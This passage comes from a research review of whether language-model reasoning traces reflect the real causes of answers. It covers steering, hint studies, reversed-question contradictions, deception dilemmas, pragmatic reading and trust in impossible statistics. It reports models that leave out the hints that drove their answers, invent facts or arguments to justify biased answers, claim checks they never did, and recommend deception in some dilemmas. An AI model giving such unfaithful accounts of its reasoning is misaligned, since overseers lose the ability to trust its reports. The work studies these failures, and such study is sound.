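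GPT-5-mini then checked the traces behind the flipped answers for false premises and for conclusions that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues highlight two kinds of bad trace. In a confabulation, the model invents a premise and argues validly from it. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so judged a sentence about him plausible. In a non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. In one example, the prompt said that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and Gemma 2 2B repeated this but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

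Cox and colleagues use confabulation as evidence that steering leaves the model's ability to reason intact, since choosing a false premise that supports a given conclusion takes some skill. They use non-entailment as evidence that steering doesn't work by changing the content of the trace, because in those cases the answer changed while the trace stayed correct. Both arguments are weaker than they look. In a sample of 200 of the judged traces, 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments, but 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. The share of traces with both faults grew with steering strength, so many of the changed answers do look like the result of degraded reasoning. The judge also gave the same label on a second reading only 81.5% of the time.

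The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer. This could change the choice between "yes" and "no" directly, without altering any answer the model had formed at the colon, and so produce non-entailments. Stopping the push before the answer would separate the two effects, but the researchers leave that to later work.

Cox and colleagues' method worked poorly on the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its probes were much weaker than those of the instruction-tuned models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering hardly beat the random baseline on any task, including anachronisms. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on the text of its trace, but acknowledge that their steering method may not suit such models. Either way, a predictable answer may influence the result less in a reasoning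 model than in an instruction-tuned one.

### Confident answers and the traces they produce

Steering is artificial. Wan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in unaltered models by comparing traces on questions where the direct answer was confident with traces where it was not. They borrow the idea of confirmation bias from psychology, where it means looking for evidence, and interpreting it, in ways that favour what one already thinks. With B for the model's prior belief, their two-stage description of a reasoned answer becomes

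P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

so the belief can affect both what the model writes and what it concludes from the writing. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, again taking the direct answer as a proxy for the belief. Their most detailed results come from Mistral-7B on a set of commonsense questions.

When Mistral's direct answer was confident, reasoning usually didn't change whether the answer was right, however far off the direct answer was. When the direct answer was uncertain, reasoning corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong. The traces for confident answers were shorter, with a larger share explaining the chosen option and fewer reasons for rejecting the others. How relevant and explicit a trace was had a large effect on the final answer when the model had started out unsure, and a much smaller effect when it had started out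 confident.

Some of this would happen without any bias. A confident answer ought to take more evidence to overturn, and an easy question needs only a short trace. Cases where the model is confident and wrong are more informative, because a fair review of the options would have an error to correct. The traces mostly failed to correct these answers. Ignorance could still explain this, since a 7-billion-parameter model that lacks a fact can't find it by writing a longer trace.

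A second version of StrategyQA states the facts that its questions normally leave out, which gives a partial check on whether missing knowledge limits the benefit of a trace. With these facts in the prompt, the gain in accuracy from a trace rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3 8B, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo 2 7B. Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the small original gain for the first two models, but the small gain for OLMo 2 7B has some other cause.

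In the most direct test, Wan and colleagues had one model, the reader, answer from another model's trace. They chose questions where the trace clearly supported an option that the reader had not picked in its direct answer, and counted how often the reader followed the trace. Readers that had been confident in their direct answers followed it in 38–51% of cases, and readers that had been unsure followed it in 57–83%. The measure counts agreement whether or not the trace was right, so resisting the trace is not always a mistake. Still, a confident direct answer that persists despite a clear argument against it behaves much as a belief should.

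### Hints that the trace leaves out

To show that a trace omits the cause of an answer, a researcher has to know the cause, so researchers usually introduce one themselves. They ask a question once normally and once with a hint pointing to a particular option, usually a wrong one. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the hint appears in the trace as a reason for the answer.

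In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of biasing a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions the bias. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the worked examples, such as by arranging the answers in a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. Models followed these cues and wrote explanations that never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models with six types of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

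Some answers move to the hinted option by chance, and a trace can't be expected to cite a hint that had no effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who adopt the scoring of Yanda Chen's team, describe a correction for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 answers in 100 move to the hinted option when chance alone would have moved 5, and that 6 of the 20 traces cite the hint as a reason for the answer. The raw rate is 6 / 20, or 30%. Only 15 of the 20 moves, or 75%, are due to the hint, so the corrected score is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40.

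Young ran the largest follow-up on newer models. He put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, some released as late as early 2026, and added six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the traces from these cases relied on the hint, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.07).

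The result depended heavily on the judge. Young's second method accepted any trace containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to three other models.

| What the hint claims | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Key phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata in the prompt lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
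| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the methods give different results. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on him. In a trace, the model can mention the professor's opinion, go through the options, and reach his conclusion, apparently on the merits. The hint may have biased the whole review without being given as a reason, and a reader can't tell from the trace whether it did.

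For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports 74.8%, while Yanda Chen's team reports 39%. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser criterion. The chance correction can't explain the gap, because it only raises scores and Young didn't apply it. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's hints were harmful, so his rates may overstate how often models acknowledge hints that happen to be right.

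Young also reports, from a rough keyword count, that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for an acknowledgement.

### How a misleading trace can still decide the answer

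Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two of these hints, the professor and the metadata, on their instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models. The table shows the corrected scores for one model of each kind, all with 32 billion parameters. A score of 1 would mean that the model credits the hint in every trace.

| Hint and test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) |
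|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, CSQA | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Professor, CSQA | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Metadata, GPQA | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Professor, GPQA | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The instruction-tuned model almost never credited the hint. This agrees with *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), which reports that reasoning models articulate such cues significantly better than other models. Scores also varied with the type of hint, and the smaller distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 0.42 and 0.46 on the professor hint but 0.02 and 0.00 on the metadata hint.

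In the smaller distilled models, confidence in the hinted option often rose over the course of a trace that never mentioned the hint, and it followed a similar pattern when the trace did mention it. The researchers had expected that when a trace didn't mention the hint, the model's confidence would be high from the start and stay flat, with the reasoning having no effect on the answer.

The hint plausibly works through the trace. Suppose a question asks where to find magazines alongside many other printed works, and the prompt includes a hint that a professor favours "train station". This might make the model begin with the kiosks on station platforms instead of with bookshops. Every later sentence builds on the kiosks, so they do help cause the answer, but the trace doesn't explain why the model began with them. A researcher who forced an answer before the trace would miss much of the hint's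 effect, while one who read the trace would see an argument that did lead to the answer. The reasoned answer then depends as much on the prompt as on what the model believed about magazines.

### Answering no to a question and to its reverse

Planted hints are also artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a way to detect misleading reasoning traces without them. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", excluding pairs where the same answer to both could be right. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, contradicts itself.

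In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern, and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, which, like the first argument, looks reasonable on its own.

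The test covered 4,834 pairs on subjects such as locations and film release dates, with ten reasoned answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, so at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same word.
- Across all questions comparing the same property in the same way, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
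- The question that the model got wrong more often was one where the right answer went against that lean.

These conditions exclude a model that is merely unsure, because it would split its answers on each question. They select cases where a bias toward yes or no seems to affect the answers more than the facts do.

The rates ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous despite the filter, so the lowest rates may reflect ambiguous questions as much as unfaithful traces. When they collected up to 100 answers per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

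Models justify the contradictory answers in two main ways. They change the facts, for example by giving one film different release dates in the two answers, or they change the argument, as Gemini did. The changed facts could come from faulty recall, since rewording a question may lead the model to recall a different date, and the answer would then follow from the date. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the models often keep the correct value for one question and alter it for the reverse, in whichever way preserves the favoured answer. They also point to pairs in which the model used the same facts for both questions and changed only the argument. Those made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, and faulty recall can't explain them. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts alone, and faulty recall remains a possible explanation for those.

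Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. It declined to decide at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions with the short budget and on 6.5% with the long one, where the researchers found that it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no. This is good evidence for the construction account on questions where the model lacks the facts, because with more reasoning the model gave answers that it would otherwise have admitted it didn't have.

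Misleading traces also appear behind correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam, a hard American university math contest. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, found that it failed, claimed to have examined the constraints carefully, and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works. The trace contains no proof. When shown the step in a separate chat, the model called it invalid. It had presumably guessed the answer and claimed a careful examination to cover the missing argument.

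### The same reasoning before opposite answers

In the river example, Gemini kept its answer and changed its reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) looked for models that changed their answer while keeping their reasoning, and included more recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study gave models a document with a false answer to a factual question. In one version, the prompt showed the model's earlier answer and then the document. In the other, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

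Among the obscure facts, 71 pairs of responses reached opposite answers to the same question. On a measure of text similarity, the traces in these pairs scored 0.784, close to the 0.817 for traces that reached the same answer and far above the 0.140 for traces about unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked about Tsutomu Seki, listed the same facts both times: a Japanese astronomer, a comet found in 1965, guitar lessons. It rejected the document's answer in one response, but in the other it allowed that there might be another Seki who was a politician, as the document claimed, and accepted the answer.

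He concludes that the recited facts hardly depend on the decision. The sample is small, at 3 to 13 pairs per model, and the similarity measure mostly reflects the topic. Two traces can share every fact and differ only in one sentence about whether to trust the document, and that sentence may have decided the answer. The two prompts also asked for different things, so a change of answer needn't be a contradiction. But the Seki traces illustrate a limit on reading beliefs from reasoning. The model's view of Seki was the same in both, and the answers differed because it trusted the document to different degrees.

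### When a predictable answer is a belief

Cox and colleagues interpret their probe direction as a sign of what the model believes before it reasons. This requires the probe to have picked up a view about the question, but it could have picked up a bias instead. Suppose a model answers "no" to 80% of questions about film dates and to 20% of questions about book lengths, whatever the films and books are. A probe that only recognised the type of question would reach an AUC of 0.80 without any information about the particular film or book. Arcuschin and colleagues report that probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began, so internal states do contain biases of this kind.

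Question difficulty could make a probe misleading in a similar way. If a model tends to answer "implausible" when a sentence is about an athlete it doesn't recognise, a probe that detects how familiar the name is will predict many of its answers, even though this tendency isn't a belief about what the athlete did.

When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into words, they mostly got general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. This is more encouraging than finding a habit would be, because noticing that an iPhone could not have been at Iwo Jima is a good reason for the answer. The researchers also caution that a model probably has no internal feature meaning "my answer is A".

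Their sports results for Gemma 2 9B show that a probe can predict answers the model doesn't reliably give without its trace. The probe predicted the model's final answers with an AUC of 0.956, but 52% of the correct answers changed when an ellipsis replaced the trace, which is no better than chance. The unfamiliar format may partly explain this. The model may also have represented something relevant, such as whether the athlete and the action belong to the same sport, and needed the trace to turn it into an answer. If so, the answer was predictable because the model already had the grounds for it, as the inference account holds, though it had not yet drawn the conclusion.

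Reversed questions would make a better test. Swapping the two places in a question should flip the output of a probe that detects where they lie, but not the output of one that detects a habit of answering "no". Cox and colleagues shuffled the option letters, which rules out a habit of choosing "A", but they didn't reverse the questions. Steering can't distinguish these two kinds of probe, because steering along a direction that encodes a general readiness to say "no" would also flip answers.

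The confident direct answers in Wan and colleagues' experiments come closer to the working definition of belief, since many of them stayed the same after the model's own chain-of-thought and after an opposing argument from another model. But the experiments can't rule out that some of this stability comes from a fixed bias towards one kind of answer, because they used only one wording of each question.

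## Questions on which reasoning pushes answers one way

Reasoning itself can also push a model towards one kind of answer. If it keeps moving answers in the same direction across many different questions, chance is a poor explanation, because random changes would go in both directions.

Suppose a model gives the honest answer to a dilemma with probability p, whether or not it reasons first. The chance that it answers honestly when asked directly and deceptively after reasoning is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Across many dilemmas, the two kinds of flip should therefore be about equally common, even if the model is nearly always honest. If 40 answers flip, at least 30 of them would flip towards honesty by chance in only about one in 900 experiments. The flip rate doesn't show this imbalance, because it is the same whether the 40 flips split 20 to 20 or 40 to 0.

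Reasoning could also disrupt a model, so that it sometimes picks between the two answers at random. That would push the totals towards 50%, so a model that answers honestly 80% of the time without reasoning would do so less often with it.

Even if reasoning consistently pushes answers one way, that doesn't identify the cause. The model's premises may imply the new answer, as on the inference account. The same consideration may appear in most reasoning traces and decide the answer there, which fits the construction account. Or reasoning may strengthen a habit, such as answering "yes". Telling these apart requires controls and many changed answers, but Madur's models changed at most nine moral verdicts each.

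### Dilemmas in which honesty has a cost

The dilemma about the teammate's credit comes from DoubleBind, a set of scenarios in *Think Before You Lie* in which being honest means giving something up. In this one, telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The Google DeepMind researchers also added such losses to scenarios from an existing set, DailyDilemmas. In one of these, a player in an online match must choose between reporting a bug and using it to win the prize money.

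Each scenario has an honest and a deceptive option, in random order. For the direct answer, the researchers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" right after the scenario. For the reasoned answer, they told the model to deliberate first, either for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length, and then read the probabilities. The main tests used instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

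In their direct answers, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the downside of honesty grew. Reasoning made them more honest in all three families, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, by almost the same amount at low, medium and high thinking levels. The opposite seems true of people, who were more honest in deception games when they had to decide quickly, according to experiments that the paper cites.

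Position bias explains only part of the shift. The models favoured whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this bias. A weaker bias alone would raise honesty when the deceptive option came last and lower it when the honest option came last. But honesty rose in both orders for nearly every model and reasoning length, and it rose more when the deceptive option came last.

### Predicting the choice from the trace

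If a trace builds a case for its conclusion, a reader should be able to predict the conclusion from it. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to do this with traces from Gemma 3 27B, half of which ended in an honest recommendation and half in a deceptive one. They cut each trace just before it revealed the decision, which left 996 words on average. Gemini predicted the decision correctly for 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones. The researchers describe 53% as chance level and conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the shift.

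A reader who guessed would be right about half of the traces of each kind. Given 100 deceptive and 100 honest traces, this reader would predict deception for 53 of the deceptive ones and only 3 of the honest ones, so 95% of its predictions of deception would be correct. About half of the deceptive traces must therefore have contained a clear sign that they would end in deception. The reader took the others to be honest, perhaps because it assumed honesty by default.

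It also matters where the reasoning is cut off. In one scenario, a babysitter has secretly given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma lists the pros and cons of admitting that the child ate it and of the babysitter claiming that she did. The reader's copy stops there. Gemma then recommends the lie because it protects the child and keeps a job that pays $300 an hour. The reader had seen both reasons on the list, but not how Gemma weighed them.

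In a second test, the researchers cut traces from three models after 1,000 words, even if the decision had already appeared. Accuracy was 93–99% on honest traces and 70–81% on deceptive ones.

### Are deceptive answers less stable?

The researchers' explanation is that deception is metastable, meaning that a small disturbance is enough to dislodge it. They picture the network's possible internal states as a landscape in which honest answers occupy a large region and deceptive answers a few small ones. Writing a trace moves the model around this landscape, so it tends to end up in the honest region, whatever the trace contains.

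To support this, they show that deceptive answers flip more often than honest ones when they reword the scenario, sample a new trace, or add random noise to the network's internal states as it generates text. This noise has no preferred direction, unlike the steering that Cox and colleagues used to push models towards a wrong answer.

However, when answers are random, the less common one flips more often. Suppose a model randomly picks the honest option 80% of the time on every dilemma. On a second try, 80% of its deceptive answers flip and 20% of its honest ones do. But only a fifth of its answers are deceptive, so the same number flip each way (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2) and the model becomes no more honest. With one answer in five deceptive, disturbance raises honesty only if deceptive answers flip at more than four times the rate of honest ones.

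Forcing the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning gives better evidence. In a sample with equal numbers of traces that moved towards honesty and away from it, the model kept to an honest answer for longer stretches than to a deceptive one.

They also looked for gaps in the deceptive regions. They took two traces that ended in the same answer, moved in small steps from one trace's internal state just before the final choice to the other's, and checked whether the answer's probability stayed above 0.5 all the way. The table shows how often it did.

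| Model | Honest pairs | Deceptive pairs | Honest pairs, with noise | Deceptive pairs, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The deceptive regions have gaps in Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B. In the two smallest models they hardly differ from the honest regions, although reasoning also made those models' families more honest.

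Three other results are hard to reconcile with the explanation. Noise had little effect on direct answers, the ones that reasoning has to change. The researchers suggest that this is because they could add noise only once, instead of at every token of a trace. Some answers also became honest as soon as the prompt asked for deliberation, before the model had written anything, so the instruction must cause part of the shift. Finally, Gemini 3 Flash did not become more honest at higher thinking levels, as it should have if the shift came from movement through the landscape.

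The researchers also argue that the shift depends on each model's own landscape, because different models changed their answers on different scenarios. On average, only 17% of the scenarios that flipped to honesty in at least one of two models flipped in both. But when about 80% of direct answers are already honest, at most about 20% can flip that way, and two unrelated sets of that size would overlap by only 11%. The observed overlap is higher, so the scenarios probably matter too.

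A simpler explanation is that the prompt presents the model with a sum of money, and reasoning adds reasons to be honest, such as the risk of discovery or the loss of trust. Replacing the reasoning traces with unrelated text of the same length would test this. If movement alone makes the model more honest, the unrelated text should have the same effect. The paper doesn't report such a test.

When a deceptive direct answer flips as soon as the wording changes, the honest answer fits the working definition of belief better. It is not known whether the honest answer also fits how the model acts. The researchers only had models recommend what a person in the scenario should do, and didn't test what a model does when it can gain something by deceiving someone itself. Their results therefore can't show whether a model's direct or reasoned recommendations better predict its behavior in that situation.

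### Reading "some" and "or" literally

Someone who hears "some students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did. Linguists call this a scalar implicature. The sentence has a pragmatic reading ("some but not all") and a literal one ("at least one"), which is still true if everyone passed. Similarly, "or" often suggests "not both".

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking affects these readings in 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. A typical question gives a speaker's statement, such as "Some boys play", and asks whether the model would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". A "yes" answer reflects the pragmatic reading.

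Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models more literal on at least one of the two words. If thinking had no effect, only about two would appear to become more literal by chance. Four models became more pragmatic, one became more literal only in the yes-or-no format, and five showed no reliable change. Random answering can't explain the result, since Qwen3-32B's pragmatic readings of "some" fell from 65% to 15%, far below the 50% that random answers would give.

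The table shows the change in the share of pragmatic readings, in percentage points. For GPT-OSS and GPT-5, it compares the lowest reasoning effort with the highest, so the lowest-effort answers may already involve some reasoning. The last two columns come from a three-way question, which asks whether, if the first sentence is true, the second must be true, may be true or must be false.

| Model | "some", yes or no | "or", yes or no | "some", three-way | "or", three-way |
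|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −31.4 | −33.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | +10.3 | +23.2 | −22.8 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | – | – |

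Thinking did not make the models interpret language more literally in general. Qwen3-8B improved by 10.7 points at understanding figurative language and by 17.5 points on one test set of indirect answers to questions. One preregistered criterion also failed, because Qwen3-14B's pooled score over all the scalar words in the main test set didn't fall.

### Ruling out a habit of saying yes or no

A model that says "no" more often after thinking would look more literal in the yes-or-no format. Kou and colleagues checked for this by asking the question without the speaker's sentence. GPT-5 then said "yes" 26.9 points more often at high effort, which would make it look more pragmatic. A growing tendency to say "no" therefore can't explain its shift toward literal answers.

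They also reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had seemed to become more pragmatic with thinking, but on the reworded question it became 13 points less pragmatic. Together with the three-way results, this suggests that much of its apparent shift was a growing tendency to say "yes". Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings, by contrast, rose by 22.7 points from almost zero with the reworded question, so its yes-or-no result depends partly on the wording.

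The three-way question avoids "yes" and "no", and 21 of the 24 models that answered it on the full set became more literal with thinking on at least one word. But it asks what follows from a sentence, not what the speaker believes, so a model might reasonably treat it as a logic exercise. Some models also gave almost no pragmatic answers to it even without thinking, so their share of pragmatic answers could hardly fall. The strongest evidence comes from models such as Qwen3-32B, which became much more literal in both formats.

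The researchers also tested whether their way of stopping the reasoning affected the answers. Qwen3's standard phrase for ending a trace early mentions the user's limited time, which might encourage a different answer. At 1,024 tokens, pragmatic readings of "some" in Qwen3-8B fell by 21.8 points with the phrase and by 24.4 with only the marker that closes the thinking block.

The length of the trace made a much bigger difference. With 128 tokens of thinking, pragmatic readings of "some" were 37.2 points more common than without thinking, and they fell below that baseline only somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Cutting complete traces short gave the same pattern. Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading 35.8% of the time with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% with the complete trace. A researcher would therefore report that reasoning makes this model more pragmatic if the limit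 were 128 tokens, but less pragmatic if it were 1,024.

Kou and colleagues conclude that models first entertain the pragmatic reading and later cancel it. They report this pattern in 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", but a trace needed only one pragmatic answer, at any of up to eight cuts, to count. A model that gave the pragmatic reading 35% of the time at each of eight cuts, independently, would do so at least once in 97% of traces. The average share of pragmatic answers at each cut is better evidence, and in Qwen3-32B it falls without rising first.

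The opening of the trace also affects which reading the model chooses. When the researchers opened Qwen3-32B's trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the model chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 29.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% without an added sentence and 10.3% with a neutral one of the same length. The construction account predicts this kind of sensitivity. Both readings are legitimate, so the model isn't working towards a single correct answer, and the trace seems to favour the reading that matches the question it addresses, either what the words strictly imply or what the speaker meant.

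### Which reading fits the model's other answers?

One way to choose between the two readings is to see which goes with a better understanding of context. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on ImplicatureX, an existing test that includes cases where the usual inference holds and cases where the context cancels it. The last row is the mean of the other two.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | Up to 512 tokens | No cap |
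|---|---|---|---|
| Inference holds | 100.0% | 89.9% | 65.2% |
| Context cancels it | 46.4% | 85.5% | 94.2% |
| Mean | 73.2% | 87.7% | 79.7% |

The model drew the inference too readily with thinking off and rejected too many good inferences with unlimited thinking. It answered best after a moderate amount of reasoning, so neither its direct answer nor its fully reasoned answer is the best measure of how well it understands context.

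GPT-OSS-120B did better with less reasoning on a related test. "Some" suggests "not all" mainly when the speaker has checked every case. The model drew this inference more often when the speaker had checked everything than when the speaker had checked only part, by 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 points at high effort. Most other models took little account of what the speaker knew.

For some models, training brought the direct answer closer to the reasoned one. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, thinking lowered the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" by 32.1 points after preference tuning but by only 2.6 points at the end of reinforcement learning, because the direct answers had also become more literal. Training on reasoning traces doesn't always have this effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B read "some" pragmatically in 85.9% of its direct answers, compared with 41.0% for the model it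 was built from.

Kou and colleagues warn that an assistant with thinking on may read "some of the tests failed" as allowing that all of them failed. Their experiments measure only which reading a model chooses. They don't show how it would act on that message, such as whether it would rerun every test or only the ones that failed, or whether its own use of "some" matches the reading it gives directly or the one it gives after reasoning.

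### A bias that reasoning does not correct

Reasoning doesn't always push answers one way, even when a model has plenty to reconsider. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then give their own estimate. The test concerns one source, an analyst. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with

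SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 that it followed the analyst. In one chat, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst at 49%. An estimate of 53.5% would score 0.86.

Some versions of the analyst's message contained impossible statistics. In one, a sample of 2,400 accounts gave a retention rate of 75% with a confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size should give an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%.

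When the other sources all disagreed with the analyst, impossible statistics moved the estimates of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B about as much as valid ones did, with SPI scores within 0.03 of each other whether thinking was on or off. A separate table of results with thinking on gives Sonnet 0.64 for impossible statistics and 0.72 for valid ones, so it may discount impossible figures slightly. Turning thinking on raised the influence that Qwen3 32B gave the analyst for a sound method and good statistics, compared with a bare claim, from 0.11 to 0.24. For the Claude models, this difference changed by 0.05 or less.

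The bias seems to be in place before any reasoning. In one test, the researchers filled in the start of Qwen3 32B's reply so that it had to give its estimate next. Valid and impossible statistics still had nearly the same effect at each layer of the network. Probes could tell valid from impossible figures when the model read a claim alone, but did no better than chance when the claim was part of the chat. The model may therefore have started its reasoning with no internal signal that a figure was impossible.

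A model's direct answer and its reasoned answer can agree, and both can conflict with what it answers when asked about the same figures on their own. When the researchers showed the models the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six in the study (these four, GPT-5.4 and OLMo 3.1) identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat, Sonnet questioned the customer retention figures in 29.4% of its traces, and in 48% of those it still endorsed the analyst.

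Pradhan and Goley also added a checklist to the prompt, telling the model to check whether each source's precision matched its sample size, whether its correlations were too high to be real and whether its method suited the study. They conclude that this produced only blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible figures less also tended to trust valid ones less. Judging by their own SPI scores, though, the checklist seems to have worked better than that.

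| Model | No checklist: valid | No checklist: impossible | Checklist: valid | Checklist: impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

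The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. In GPT-5.4, it nearly halved the influence of impossible figures but hardly changed that of valid ones. The models could therefore use what they knew about statistics to weigh sources, at least in part, but they rarely considered it in their reasoning unless the prompt brought it up. Because the models reasoned before answering, the test doesn't show whether the checklist would also improve their direct answers.

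## Whether preferences are built in the act of answering

The checklist in Pradhan and Goley's experiment made models apply statistical knowledge they already had. It is less obvious that a model has an opinion before it is asked for one. Psychologists and economists have similarly argued since the 1970s about whether asking people what they prefer uncovers a preference they already had or they make one up while answering.

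Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the dispute with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The third umpire's view matches the construction account, which holds that people form preferences in the act of answering. Simon et al. (2008) mention another common comparison, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

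### Prices and choices that disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each. The "P bet" offered a high chance of winning a modest amount, and the "$ bet" offered a lower chance of winning much more. In one pair, the P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $ bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

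Someone with a single settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. The table shows how often people priced the other bet higher.

| Experiment | People | Price asked for | Chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet but priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imaginary bets | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% of P choices | 6% of $ choices |
| 2, imaginary bets | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
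| 3, real bets | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

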